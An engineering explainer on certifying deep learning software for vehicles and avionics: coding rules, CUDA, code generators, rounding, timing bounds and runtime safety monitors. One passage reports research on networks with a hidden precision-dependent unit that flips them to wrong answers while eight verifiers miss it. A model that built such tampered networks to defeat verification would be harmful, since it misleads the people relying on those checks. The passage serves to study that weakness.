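Engineers define and train networks in Python, for which MISRA has no guidelines. The Python commands call a large C++ runtime, so the C++ edition applies. All About Industries' *Safety-critical software* counts 179 guidelines in it, 175 of them rules. Several conflict with common habits in numerical code. Rule 8.2.2 bans C-style type casts, and Rule 7.11.2 forbids passing an array to a function as a bare pointer, according to MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rules and Directives*. Rule 21.6.3 restricts advanced memory management. Frameworks rely on it to manage their own memory pools, which is faster than requesting a new block for every intermediate result.

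Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One* reports that one rule had unintentionally banned CRTP, a safe and widely used template technique. The 2026 corrections removed this obstacle for deep learning software such as TensorFlow, which uses Eigen, a mathematics library built on CRTP.

A framework also decides at run time which code to execute. For a matrix multiplication, the runtime chooses among several versions according to the processor, the number format and the shape of the data. A reviewer can't tell from the source which version will run in the car, so testers have to test every version or show that the ones they leave out can never run. The choice also affects how long the calculation takes and how much memory it needs. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues call tests of time and memory use mandatory for safety-related real-time systems and find that the complexity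 of driving software makes them hard to do.

Many of the fastest versions come from GPU libraries that the manufacturer supplies only in binary form, but a MISRA checker needs source code. Qt's *MISRA® Compliance Checking Guide* tells users to apply the rules to the source of every library and states that Qt's tool does not analyse binaries. The supplier of a closed library may issue its own statement of compliance, but the carmaker then has to accept much of that statement on trust.

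Finally, both frameworks publish new versions several times a year. A deviation applies to particular places in the code, so after each update the team has to repeat the analysis and check which deviations are still valid. The team could instead freeze one version for the life of the car, but it would then have to fix any bugs discovered later itself.

How much non-compliance matters is debatable. According to MISRA, compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for the quality of code from outside a project. Rewriting proven code to satisfy the rules can also introduce new defects. PyTorch's many users have probably found more of its bugs than a small team would find in a new program. But most of them run it on servers, where an operator can restart a crashed job, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly it would respond in a car or how it would handle inputs from a failing camera.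 A carmaker can use a long track record to support a deviation, but it still has to review every violation, which is rarely practical for a complete framework.

### Baidu's Apollo

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is a complete product that includes deep learning software. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (2019), Tabani, Kosmidis and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center compared Apollo with many of ISO 26262's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. They noted that autonomous driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and that much of it was written for the mainstream market, so how far it follows the safety guidelines is uncertain until it is measured.

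In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined a later version, Apollo 5.0. They read its documentation and code, searched for model files by their extensions, and discarded outdated copies. The system contained 566,127 lines of C and C++, 36,233 lines of Python and 28 trained models. The models recognised traffic lights and lanes, detected obstacles, and predicted where other road users would go.

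Most of the models for traffic lights and laser scanners used Caffe, many of those for predicting movement used PyTorch, and others used Baidu's own Paddle or Nvidia's TensorRT. Mixing frameworks adds work to a MISRA check because some rules apply to the whole program. For example, one C rule requires each shared function or variable to have exactly one definition, and two libraries that each follow it can still break it when combined if both define the same name.

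Engineers could also choose between four models for detecting obstacles by camera by editing a configuration file. A coding check treats that file as data, as it does the weights, so editing one word can replace the network without altering any checked code. Peng and colleagues also noted a general lack of adequate tests.

They did not count violations of coding rules, so their work doesn't update the Barcelona assessment. Since both studies, Baidu has released at least version 8.0, with a new package structure and more deep learning models, so neither study can show how well the current code would comply with coding rules.

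### GPU code

Camera networks usually run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA C++, an extension of C++. The host code runs on the main processor and starts functions called kernels, which run on the GPU in many parallel threads. Starting a kernel takes a notation that standard C++ does not have:

```
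layer<<<blocks, threads>>>(x, y);
```

An ordinary C++ checker may not be able to read this line, and MISRA C++ was not written for it. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023) fills part of the gap with 36 rules and five directives. It covers only what distinguishes CUDA from standard C++, and developers have to combine it with MISRA or a similar set. Typical examples are:

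| NVIDIA guideline | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Use CUDA only while the main program is running | Calls to a GPU that is not ready or has already shut down |
| 1.2 Wait for all GPU work before the program ends | Errors in unfinished work that nobody sees |
| 1.4 Check for errors after starting a kernel | A failed start that goes unnoticed |
| 1.14 Let all active threads reach a common waiting point | Threads that wait for others that never arrive |
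| 3.3 Use objects only on the processor they belong to | Access to memory that the other processor can't reach |
| Safety 1.2 No assembly language in GPU code | Instructions that bypass the compiler's checks |

The rules on errors deal with GPU kernels that start successfully but fail later, which can happen because the host does not wait for them to finish. The next CUDA call and those after it then return an error code that does not identify the failed operation. If a detection kernel tries to use an invalid address and the host program ignores error codes, the command to copy the results back also fails, and the host's memory still holds the objects from the previous image. The planner would then keep receiving the same list of objects while the car moves.

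NVIDIA classifies checking its libraries' error codes as an advisory rule, so a developer who ignores it needs no formal deviation. MISRA C is stricter, because Rule 17.7 requires programs to use every value a function returns. However, launching a kernel returns no value, so Rule 17.7 cannot apply there, and the programmer has to check for launch errors separately.

The two sets also differ on undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the language does not guarantee. Rule 1.3 of MISRA C forbids it entirely. NVIDIA tries to avoid it but says that "almost all production software relies on some undefined behavior". Rule 21.3 of MISRA C names only the standard library's memory allocation functions, so its wording does not cover `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, but the broader Directive 4.12 does. A project that uses both sets therefore has to resolve such questions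 itself and document its decisions.

Tools for checking CUDA code are recent. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that a version of the Axivion analyser could check CUDA code against Nvidia's guidelines and MISRA. Parasoft (2025) added what it calls "initial support" for CUDA to its own analyser the same month. These tools can check kernels that a carmaker writes itself, but not Nvidia's closed-source libraries, such as cuDNN, which many networks use for most of their computation.

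### The framework as a training tool

All of this applies to a framework that runs in the car, but many developers use PyTorch only to train the network and then run the weights with other software, such as plain C from a code generator. The framework's code then needs no MISRA check because it isn't part of the product. Its errors can still affect the car through the weights, however, so developers have to consider whether it needs tool qualification, as they do for verifiers.

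Under ISO 26262, engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or hide one. They then judge how likely a later step is to catch the error. If it is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise the team can point to experience from earlier projects, assess how the supplier develops the tool, run validation tests, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. In aviation, the companion document DO-330 defines five qualification levels, with the strictest for tools that could insert an error into Level A software.

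Suppliers of conventional tools often do part of this work for their customers. Axivion's *Automated Static Analysis*, for instance, advertises a certificate of suitability for ISO 26262 projects up to ASIL D. PyTorch and TensorFlow have no comparable certificate, so users have to assemble the evidence themselves.

A team that tests the finished network can reasonably expect to catch large errors caused by the training framework, even if it doesn't trust the framework itself. Small errors are harder to notice, because nobody knows the correct weights and two training runs never give quite the same accuracy. If a bug makes the network miss 3% of cyclists at night instead of 2%, the engineers will probably blame the data.

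The argument also fails if the same framework runs the tests. Suppose the framework shrinks camera images slightly wrong in both training and testing. The network learns to handle these images and scores well. In the car, other software shrinks the images correctly, so the network receives inputs that differ from those it was trained and tested on. The team can guard against this by running the final tests on the car's own software and hardware.

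Developers can also test individual functions of the deep learning framework, such as those that compute the slopes used in training. Each slope is the rate at which the error changes with one weight, and a few lines of independent code can check it. Suppose a weight w is 2, the input is 3 and the correct output is 5. The squared error is (2 × 3 − 5)² = 1, and the framework should report a slope of 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6. The independent code calculates the error on either side of w = 2, which is 1.0609 at w = 2.01 and 0.9409 at w = 1.99. The difference of 0.12, divided by the change of 0.02 in w, is also 6. A test suite would repeat this check for every type of layer that the network uses.

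MISRA calls for compiler validation tests to use the same options and library versions as the product, and the same principle makes sense for deep learning software. MISRA also suggests judging a tool's stability by its number of users and the faults they reported over the previous 6 to 12 months. Popular frameworks have many users and public fault records, but a new version often appears before the old one has a year of history.

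The bugs that matter most are silent ones, which give a wrong result without a crash or error message. Florian Tambon, who also led the 2021 review of certification methods, and other researchers looked for them in 1,168 closed problem reports about Keras, TensorFlow's main programming interface. They found 77 that they could reproduce. These made up 7% of the reports, but that figure is a poor guide to how often users encounter silent bugs, because people can only report the ones they notice.

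One well-known case involved how PyTorch worked with NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. Developers often change training images at random, for example by cropping or darkening them, so that the network sees more variety. To save time, PyTorch prepares the images in several parallel processes. Until a change in 2021, these processes could all start with the same NumPy random state, so they applied identical "random" changes to different images. Training finished normally, and a check of the slopes would have found nothing wrong. An engineer could have noticed the problem only by looking at the altered images.

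## Generating inference code that can be certified

Most of the coding problems of PyTorch and TensorFlow stay out of the car if the frameworks do. Engineers train the network with a framework, freeze the weights, export a description of the finished network, and generate a small C program that computes this one network. The program needs no Python and no code for training, and it can often run without an operating system. An assessor will then ask for:

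- a description of the network that everyone reads in the same way
- semantic preservation, meaning that the code computes what the trained network computed, within a stated tolerance
- traceability from each layer in the description to the code that computes it, and back
- a fixed amount of memory
- a worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on how long the code can take on given hardware

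Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, derive similar demands from the draft aviation standard for learned components. They expect developers to fix the memory allocation, the order of operations and the division of work between processors before the program starts. This kind of traceability is achievable because it links code to layers, but it does not show which requirement a weight helps to meet.

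### One description, two meanings

Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Suppose the windows are two values wide and a single row contains 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4. One value is left over, so the framework has to pad the row. With the setting "same", Keras pads on the right, so the windows are (3, 1), (2, 5) and (4), and the result is 3, 5, 4. PyTorch pads both ends equally, so the windows are (3), (1, 2) and (5, 4), and the result is 3, 2, 5.

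Gauffriau and colleagues use this difference to show why a description must state the padding on each side. Neither setting can express the other, so a converter has to insert a separate padding layer. If it doesn't, the C code still compiles, runs and produces output of the right size.

Most developers exchange networks in the ONNX format, which defines a graph of operations, the data types and the meaning of each operator. These meanings change over time. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions of the operator set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating the properties that verifiers try to prove, notes that a property's meaning depends on the ONNX version, which people sometimes fail to record. According to ONNX, loading a file does not check that it follows the specification,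 so the developer has to run the checker separately.

Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a less common format, NNEF, because its text files include every padding value and its specification defines nearly every operation. NNEF does not define when each operation may run, so they added a formal model of the execution order. Two years later, a team from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA chose ONNX because more tools support it.

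The SONNX working group, whose members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, is writing a safety profile for ONNX that restricts the format and defines it more precisely. For each operator, SONNX publishes a description in words, formulas and examples, and lists the restrictions the profile adds. Formal specifications follow from these documents. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two levels of specification, one for the mathematical meaning and one for the implementation, with a proof that the implementation matches the meaning. Developers could extract C code from the implementation level and test faster programs against it. The profile is unfinished, and Jenn's DATE 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, presented only initial results.

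*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) objects that the SONNX profile is a proprietary format without broad adoption, and that its rigid definitions of the algorithms rule out optimisations for particular hardware. The first objection is less convincing, since the group behind SONNX works within the ONNX community. The helicopter team instead describes the network in standard ONNX, designs the algorithm in the modelling tool Scade, and copies the weights across with a script.

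### How far the copy may deviate

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, turn the tolerance into a calculation. Suppose a network estimates a helicopter's weight and the requirement allows an error of at most 100 kg on the test data. The largest error of the trained network is 92 kg. For the largest error, the following always holds:

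error of the deployed network ≤ error of the trained network + largest difference between the two

The C code may therefore deviate from the trained network by up to 8 kg on any test input. If it stays within this limit, the team doesn't have to repeat the accuracy tests on the deployed version. Valot and colleagues give similar formulas for other measures, such as the mean squared error. For a classifier, the highest score has to remain the highest, so if it leads by 0.3, the answer stays the same as long as every score moves by less than 0.15. This applies only to the inputs that the team compared, and the deviation could be larger on others.

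Deviations arise even when both programs use the same weights and formulas. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 10^8 the representable numbers are 8 apart, and 10^8 + 1 − 10^8 can give 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations. Few layers add such extreme values, but summing 1,000 products takes 999 additions, and doing them in a different order can change the rounding. C compilers normally keep the written order, though options for faster arithmetic allow them to change it. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, which also changes the order.

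Some processors can also multiply and add in one step, with a single rounding at the end. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, calculating 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two steps gives 0, because the product, 1.0201, is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction. The combined step gives 0.0001. Which version is used may depend on the compiler.

Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for the description, each of which includes the ones above it:

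| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them |
| SL2 | The order of all operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | The use of registers and combined operations, and the rounding mode |

At SL3 the two programs give bit-for-bit identical outputs, so the trained network can use all of the permitted error. But reaching SL3 requires controlling the compiler as well as the code. At lower levels the team needs to hold part of the permitted error in reserve, such as the 8 kg in the example.

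Most rounding differences are tiny and matter only near a threshold. If the car brakes when the pedestrian score is at least 0.5, one program may compute 0.5000001 and brake, while the other computes 0.4999999 and does not. For an image this close to the threshold, slightly different light could also have changed the answer.

### Eight-bit integers

Quantisation causes larger deviations. It replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with smaller integers, usually 8-bit, which reduces the weights of ResNet-50 from about 100 MB to 25 MB and speeds up arithmetic on many chips. Each integer represents a multiple of a fixed step, and the program rounds every value to the nearest multiple.

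If the battery monitor's sensors cover −40 to 125 °C, 256 levels give steps of about 0.65 °C. When the sensors differ by 5.1 °C, or 7.9 steps, their rounded readings are either 7 or 8 steps apart. The monitor triggers the safe state at eight steps (5.2 °C) but not at seven (4.5 °C). The readings are seven steps apart in about 12% of cases, depending on where they fall between steps. The engineers would have to lower the limit or use more bits.

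Integers also have the advantage that the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no result overflows. A signed 8-bit integer can't hold 127 + 1, so programs normally add the products in a 32-bit integer, which has room for about 131,000 of them. A quantised network can therefore give the same result on every processor, although it differs from the network the engineers trained. Valot and colleagues found on industrial examples that the deployed versions could still meet the original requirements at reduced precision.

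### Proofs that fail in the deployed network

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can also undermine them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented methods that quickly find inputs on which two verifiers' guarantees fail. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on the computer that runs them.

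Researchers modified a network that classifies handwritten digits by adding a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and a hidden mechanism uses it to switch the network between right and wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another version's answers depended on the order of addition. With the same weights, running in PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when the GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

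Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the version that reacts to precision and the hardest of those that react to order.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a unit, so the experiment doesn't show that existing proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with are wrong. But it shows that a proof can't protect a carmaker against a supplier who manipulates the weights unless the proof covers the arithmetic that the car's computer performs. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about that computer. If the program always adds in the same known order, a verifier that uses the same order and rounding rules can give valid bounds. Generated C code on a simple processor can meet this condition, but a GPU library that determines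 the order itself does not.

Engineers can also try to verify the C code directly. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) offers 607 safety properties with known answers for testing tools that do this. Its networks come from two converters for microcontrollers, because these tools can't analyse the mix of languages in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### How ACETONE generates code

ACETONE is a code generator for avionics from ONERA, the Toulouse computing institute IRIT and Airbus. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, presented it for feed-forward networks, in which data never flows back to an earlier layer. It works as follows:

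1. The developers define each type of layer as a mathematical function.
2. ACETONE reads the description of a trained network, for example an ONNX file, and records each layer and its connections.
3. It sorts the layers so that each one comes after the layers that supply its inputs.
4. For each layer it fills in a C template with the sizes and weights, and writes the results one after another into a single function. All arrays have a fixed size.
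5. The team runs the C code and the training framework on the same data and checks that the outputs differ only by rounding.
6. OTAWA, a timing analysis tool from IRIT, calculates the worst-case execution time from the compiled program.

The code follows the order of the layers, so a reviewer can find the block for any layer. OTAWA reconstructs the possible paths through the machine code without running the program, works out how often each loop can repeat, and adds up the time for the slowest path. The layer sizes fix the number of repetitions, whereas in an ordinary program it may depend on the input.

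ACETONE's developers compared it with two other code generators, Keras2c and uTVM, a version of the TVM deep learning compiler for small processors. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) judge their own tool competitive in semantic preservation, timing and memory layout, but acknowledge that its original convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, were not very efficient.

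They therefore rewrote convolution as a matrix multiplication, which cut the measured time by 50% on average. A version that works in blocks sized for the processor's registers and caches cut it by 98% on average. Formulas for choosing the block size reduced cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory, by up to 60%. The team tested networks such as ACAS Xu and the image classifier AlexNet on an ARM Cortex-A15 processor. These results are measured times, not proven bounds on worst-case execution time (WCET). ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), a summary of De Albuquerque Silva's doctoral thesis, says that predicting the cache misses "paves the way for a static WCET analysis", so the fast version did not yet have a proven bound.

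### Why a fixed operation count does not fix the time

A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications each time it runs, each with a different weight. A processor may fetch a weight from its cache in 5 cycles but need 100 to fetch it from main memory. Timing analysis has to assume the slower case for any weight that it can't prove is in the cache, so the bound on fetching this layer's weights could be anywhere between 5 million and 100 million cycles.

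Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, avoided much of this uncertainty by using Patmos, a research processor designed for predictable timing. Their network, which has 24,320 connections, steers a model racing car and must produce a command every 100 milliseconds. At 50 MHz, the upper bound on the network's execution time was 83 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers, which are scaled integers, and 3,235 milliseconds with floating-point numbers, so only the fixed-point version was guaranteed to meet the deadline. For LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 60,000 parameters, the bounds were 752 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers and 30,381 milliseconds with floating-point numbers.

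The same team compared its generated code with TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and small computers, in a million runs on a Raspberry Pi:

| Racing network | Average time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.269 ms |
| Generated C code | 0.98 ms | 1.401 ms |

TensorFlow Lite was ten times faster on average, but its slowest run took 24 times as long as its average. Meeting a deadline depends on the slowest run, and even a million runs can't guarantee that the deadline will always be met, because the next one could be slower. Pearce and colleagues also call their generator Keras2C, but it is a different tool from the Keras2c that the ACETONE team used for comparison.

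### Four cores and an 8% gain

Aviation is moving from single-core to multi-core processors. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends ACETONE to generate code for them. The generator assigns each layer to a core in advance and writes one function per core. When one core needs a result from another, it waits for a flag in shared memory. Four cores need 24 extra variables for this exchange and 20 cores would need 760, but safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores because of certification costs.

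The test network follows GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches:

| | One core | Four cores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
| Calculated bound, branching part | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46% |
| Measured, branching part | 272 million cycles | 186 million cycles | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two early convolutions account for 83% of the single-core bound and have no parallel branches. Even if the branching part took no time, the bound would fall by only 17%. Splitting the large convolutions would help more, but ACETONE leaves such changes to the user. The measured gain for the whole network was also 8%.

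The researchers calculated the bounds for a different ARM processor from the one they measured, because OTAWA doesn't support the measured chip, and used them only to estimate the gain. They also covered interference, the delay when several cores use the memory at once, with a safety margin instead of analyzing it in detail. In the measurements, the cores interfered heavily with each other while reading the input. An aircraft developer would have to justify the size of this margin for the actual chip.

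### GPU scheduling and temperature

Execution time is harder to bound on a GPU because the hardware schedules groups of threads itself, and manufacturers rarely publish the details that a timing analysis would need. Inference frameworks often add to the difficulty by distributing work among the available processors at run time.

Temperature also affects timing. A GPU lowers its clock frequency when it gets too hot, so engineers can convert a bound in cycles to milliseconds only if they know the minimum frequency. If a network takes 20 milliseconds per image at full speed, it takes 40 at half speed and can't keep up with a camera that delivers 30 images a second.

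In *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested Nvidia's TensorRT and Baidu's PaddleInference under simulated temperature changes. They calculated the temperature with a formula for how objects warm and cool, adjusted the GPU's frequency to match, and ran altered versions of networks from two open-source driving systems. They found 18 crashes and three cases of invalid output (NaN). They attribute 11 of the 21 bugs to temperature, which led to problems such as delays or a lack of memory. The other ten had causes such as unsupported functions. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 15 of the bugs when the study appeared.

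Zou and colleagues also argue that a lower frequency makes the arithmetic less precise, but this is doubtful because a chip that works as specified gives the same result at every permitted frequency. Delays that disrupt the software are a more plausible cause. Nobody heated or cooled a car for the study, so it doesn't show how often these bugs would occur on the road, but it gives carmakers a reason to test the complete computer in a climate chamber.

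### What commercial generators promise

Suppliers have begun to sell similar generators to carmakers. dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder*, which the company lists for release in mid-November 2026, turns ONNX files into C code. dSPACE advertises MISRA compliance, static memory, predictable run-time behaviour and a built-in comparison of the code with the original network. It also says this comparison supports steps in ISO/PAS 8800, a document on the safety of AI in road vehicles, and fits the processes of ISO 26262. dSPACE names no independent assessor for these claims. The company's main examples are virtual sensors, small networks that estimate quantities such as tyre pressure.

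emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the company's open-source code generator passes about 98% of the official ONNX tests. The generator also appears on the ONNX project's public scoreboard. The tests check whether operators return the right values, but they don't assess timing, compliance with coding rules or how the company developed the tool.

A carmaker can also buy a certified runtime, a program that loads and executes networks. Its certificate covers neither the network nor the tool that converts it, and may be limited to certain versions, operators and chips. With either product, the carmaker still has to compare outputs on its own hardware and measure or calculate the timing there.

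### Small networks or fast chips

A network the size of ACAS Xu fits on a simple processor, where engineers can review the code, fix the order of every addition and calculate an upper limit on the running time. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image. At one multiplication per cycle, a 50 MHz processor like the one in the racing car would take 80 seconds. A GPU or a dedicated accelerator takes milliseconds, so developers of networks that process camera images have little choice but to use one.

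An accelerator executes its own commands rather than running C code line by line. A compiler translates whole layers into these commands, and someone has to show that each command computes what the layer requires. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) proposes a way to prove this. The method needs a formal description of the hardware, and the researchers knew of only one open-source project that provides them for machine learning accelerators. That project covers three chips, and the paper's prototype handles two of them.

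Chips that combine different kinds of hardware add to the work. Gauffriau and colleagues describe one with ARM cores, a GPU and programmable logic. If a network runs partly on an ARM core and partly in the logic, the team has to split the network's description and develop the two parts separately, the software under DO-178C and the logic under DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues think aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators and recommend multi-core processors for small and medium-sized networks for now.

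## Limiting what a wrong network output can do

Networks that process camera images are too large for most proofs and run on chips whose timing is hard to bound. A designer can assume that such a network will sometimes be wrong and surround it with conventional components that prevent the worst consequences, instead of certifying the network itself at the highest assurance level. Engineers can write requirements for these components, trace the requirements to code and test the components in the usual way.

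*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) justifies this approach by explaining that a network learns from a finite set of examples, so its output can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) bases its proposed certification scheme on detecting errors during operation and on using networks designed to be less prone to errors.

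### Clipping commands

A safety cage sits between the network and the actuator and keeps every command within fixed limits. For a network that steers a car, it could work like this:

1. The cage reads the car's speed from the wheel sensors.
2. It calculates the largest steering angle that is acceptable at that speed.
3. If the network commands a larger angle, the cage passes on the limit instead.
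4. If this happens repeatedly, the cage triggers a fallback, such as a controlled stop.

Suppose engineers limit sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². A car at speed v on a curve of radius R accelerates sideways at v²/R, and a car with 2.8 metres between its axles needs a wheel angle of roughly 2.8/R radians. The maximum wheel angle is therefore about 6.9 degrees at 30 km/h and 0.6 degrees at 100 km/h. If the network commands 20 degrees at 100 km/h on a motorway, the cage reduces the command to 0.6 degrees and the car does not skid.

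The car may still crash, because two seconds at that angle move it six metres sideways, well into the next lane. The cage can limit the size of a command but cannot check whether the command is right, because it has no information about where the lane is or who is in it.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex pattern replaces the network's command altogether when that command becomes dangerous. The pattern dates from the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

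The network outputs a command. A decision module predicts the result of carrying it out, and passes the command on only if a simple, verified controller could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the decision module return control to the high-performance controller once the vehicle is safe and stable.

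*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do the network's job. It must be able to stop the car, but it needn't be able to overtake or find an address, so it is much easier to certify than the network.

Choosing when to switch is harder. If the decision module switches only once the car is in danger, even a perfect backup may be unable to save it, but if it switches too readily, the network hardly ever drives. One solution is to calculate, several times a second, every position the car could reach in the near future. The system switches if this set touches an obstacle or overlaps with the positions another vehicle could reach. The calculation has to finish before the next command is due, which limits how detailed it can be.

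Designers also disagree about how much they need to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the work into the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller. The backup can be as simple as the fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. The other school makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks avoided collisions in groups of F-16s even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

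In the traditional simplex architecture, the backup controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed returning control to the network and retraining it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Returning control is useful, but retraining during operation produces a network that nobody has assessed.

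### A braking monitor in numbers

Suppose a network drives a car using camera images, and a separate monitor receives the distance to the nearest object in the lane from a radar. The monitor calculates the stopping distance

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time until the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. Assume that t is 0.3 seconds and that a is 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. The engineers add 3 metres for radar errors and a safety gap. The monitor overrides the network and brakes fully when the object is closer than this:

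| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.8 m | 14.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 19.2 m | 31.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 59.6 m | 107.8 m |

If the network misses a pedestrian standing in the lane, the car approaches her at 50 km/h until the radar measures a distance of 19.2 metres. It travels 4.2 metres before the brakes take effect and another 12.1 metres while braking. It stops 3 metres in front of her, whatever caused the miss. The monitor needs only a few lines of code, and testers can check it against the formula.

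However, the guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the monitor uses the dry-road deceleration on a wet road, the car hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. If it always uses the wet-road value, it brakes 12 metres too early on a dry road and may react to a car that is about to turn off.

The monitor also reacts only to objects already in the lane. If a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane starts walking towards it at 1.5 m/s when the car is 30 metres away, she enters the lane when the car is 11.5 metres away, which is too close to stop. A monitor could predict her path, but it would then need some of the complexity it was meant to avoid.

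### Detecting obstacles without a network

Critics of monitors point out that a component that protects pedestrians has to detect them. Engineers still have to certify a network if the component uses a second one, while simple signal processing may miss the same people the first network misses.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reply that a monitor needs to detect much less than the driving software does. It must detect whether something is there and how far away it is. As with Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to detect obstacles, it does not need to tell a person from a bin. Height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath.

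For this task, they used Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that groups laser scanner points by geometry. It processes a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of an embedded processor. Because people can follow each step, the researchers could analyse which obstacles it is certain to detect. In a simplified example, they write the condition as

y ≥ a·x + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the scanner. With assumed values of 0.004 for a and 0.02 metres for b, the algorithm always detects an obstacle 10 cm high at up to 20 metres. Using the dry-road values above, the car may then drive at up to 51 km/h. An assessor can check every step from the scanner's properties to the speed limit, which is impossible for a camera network.

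Bansal and colleagues also looked at four fatal crashes involving automated driving that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the Tempe crash, the software kept changing the pedestrian's classification. Those changes would not affect a monitor that ignores classes. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

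They tested the complete system in simulation with artificial detection faults, and assumed that data between components always arrives on time and intact. The method also protects only against missed obstacles. If the network misreads a red light or the signals of a school bus in the opposite lane, there may be nothing in the car's path to detect, so the critics' objection still applies to those errors.

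### Two channels and a shared cause

Another option is to give two channels the same task and brake if either detects an obstacle. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same one with a probability of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as dense fog or a faulty power supply. The probability is then

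0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

That is 5 in a million, about 500 times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

Designers therefore try to make the channels as different as possible. A radar, for instance, still works when low sun blinds the camera. The University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* describes this heterogeneous redundancy as one way to make a system safe even when its learned perception is weak. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes a monitor that compares redundant perception components while the car drives. Like differential testing, the monitor cannot reveal mistakes that the components share.

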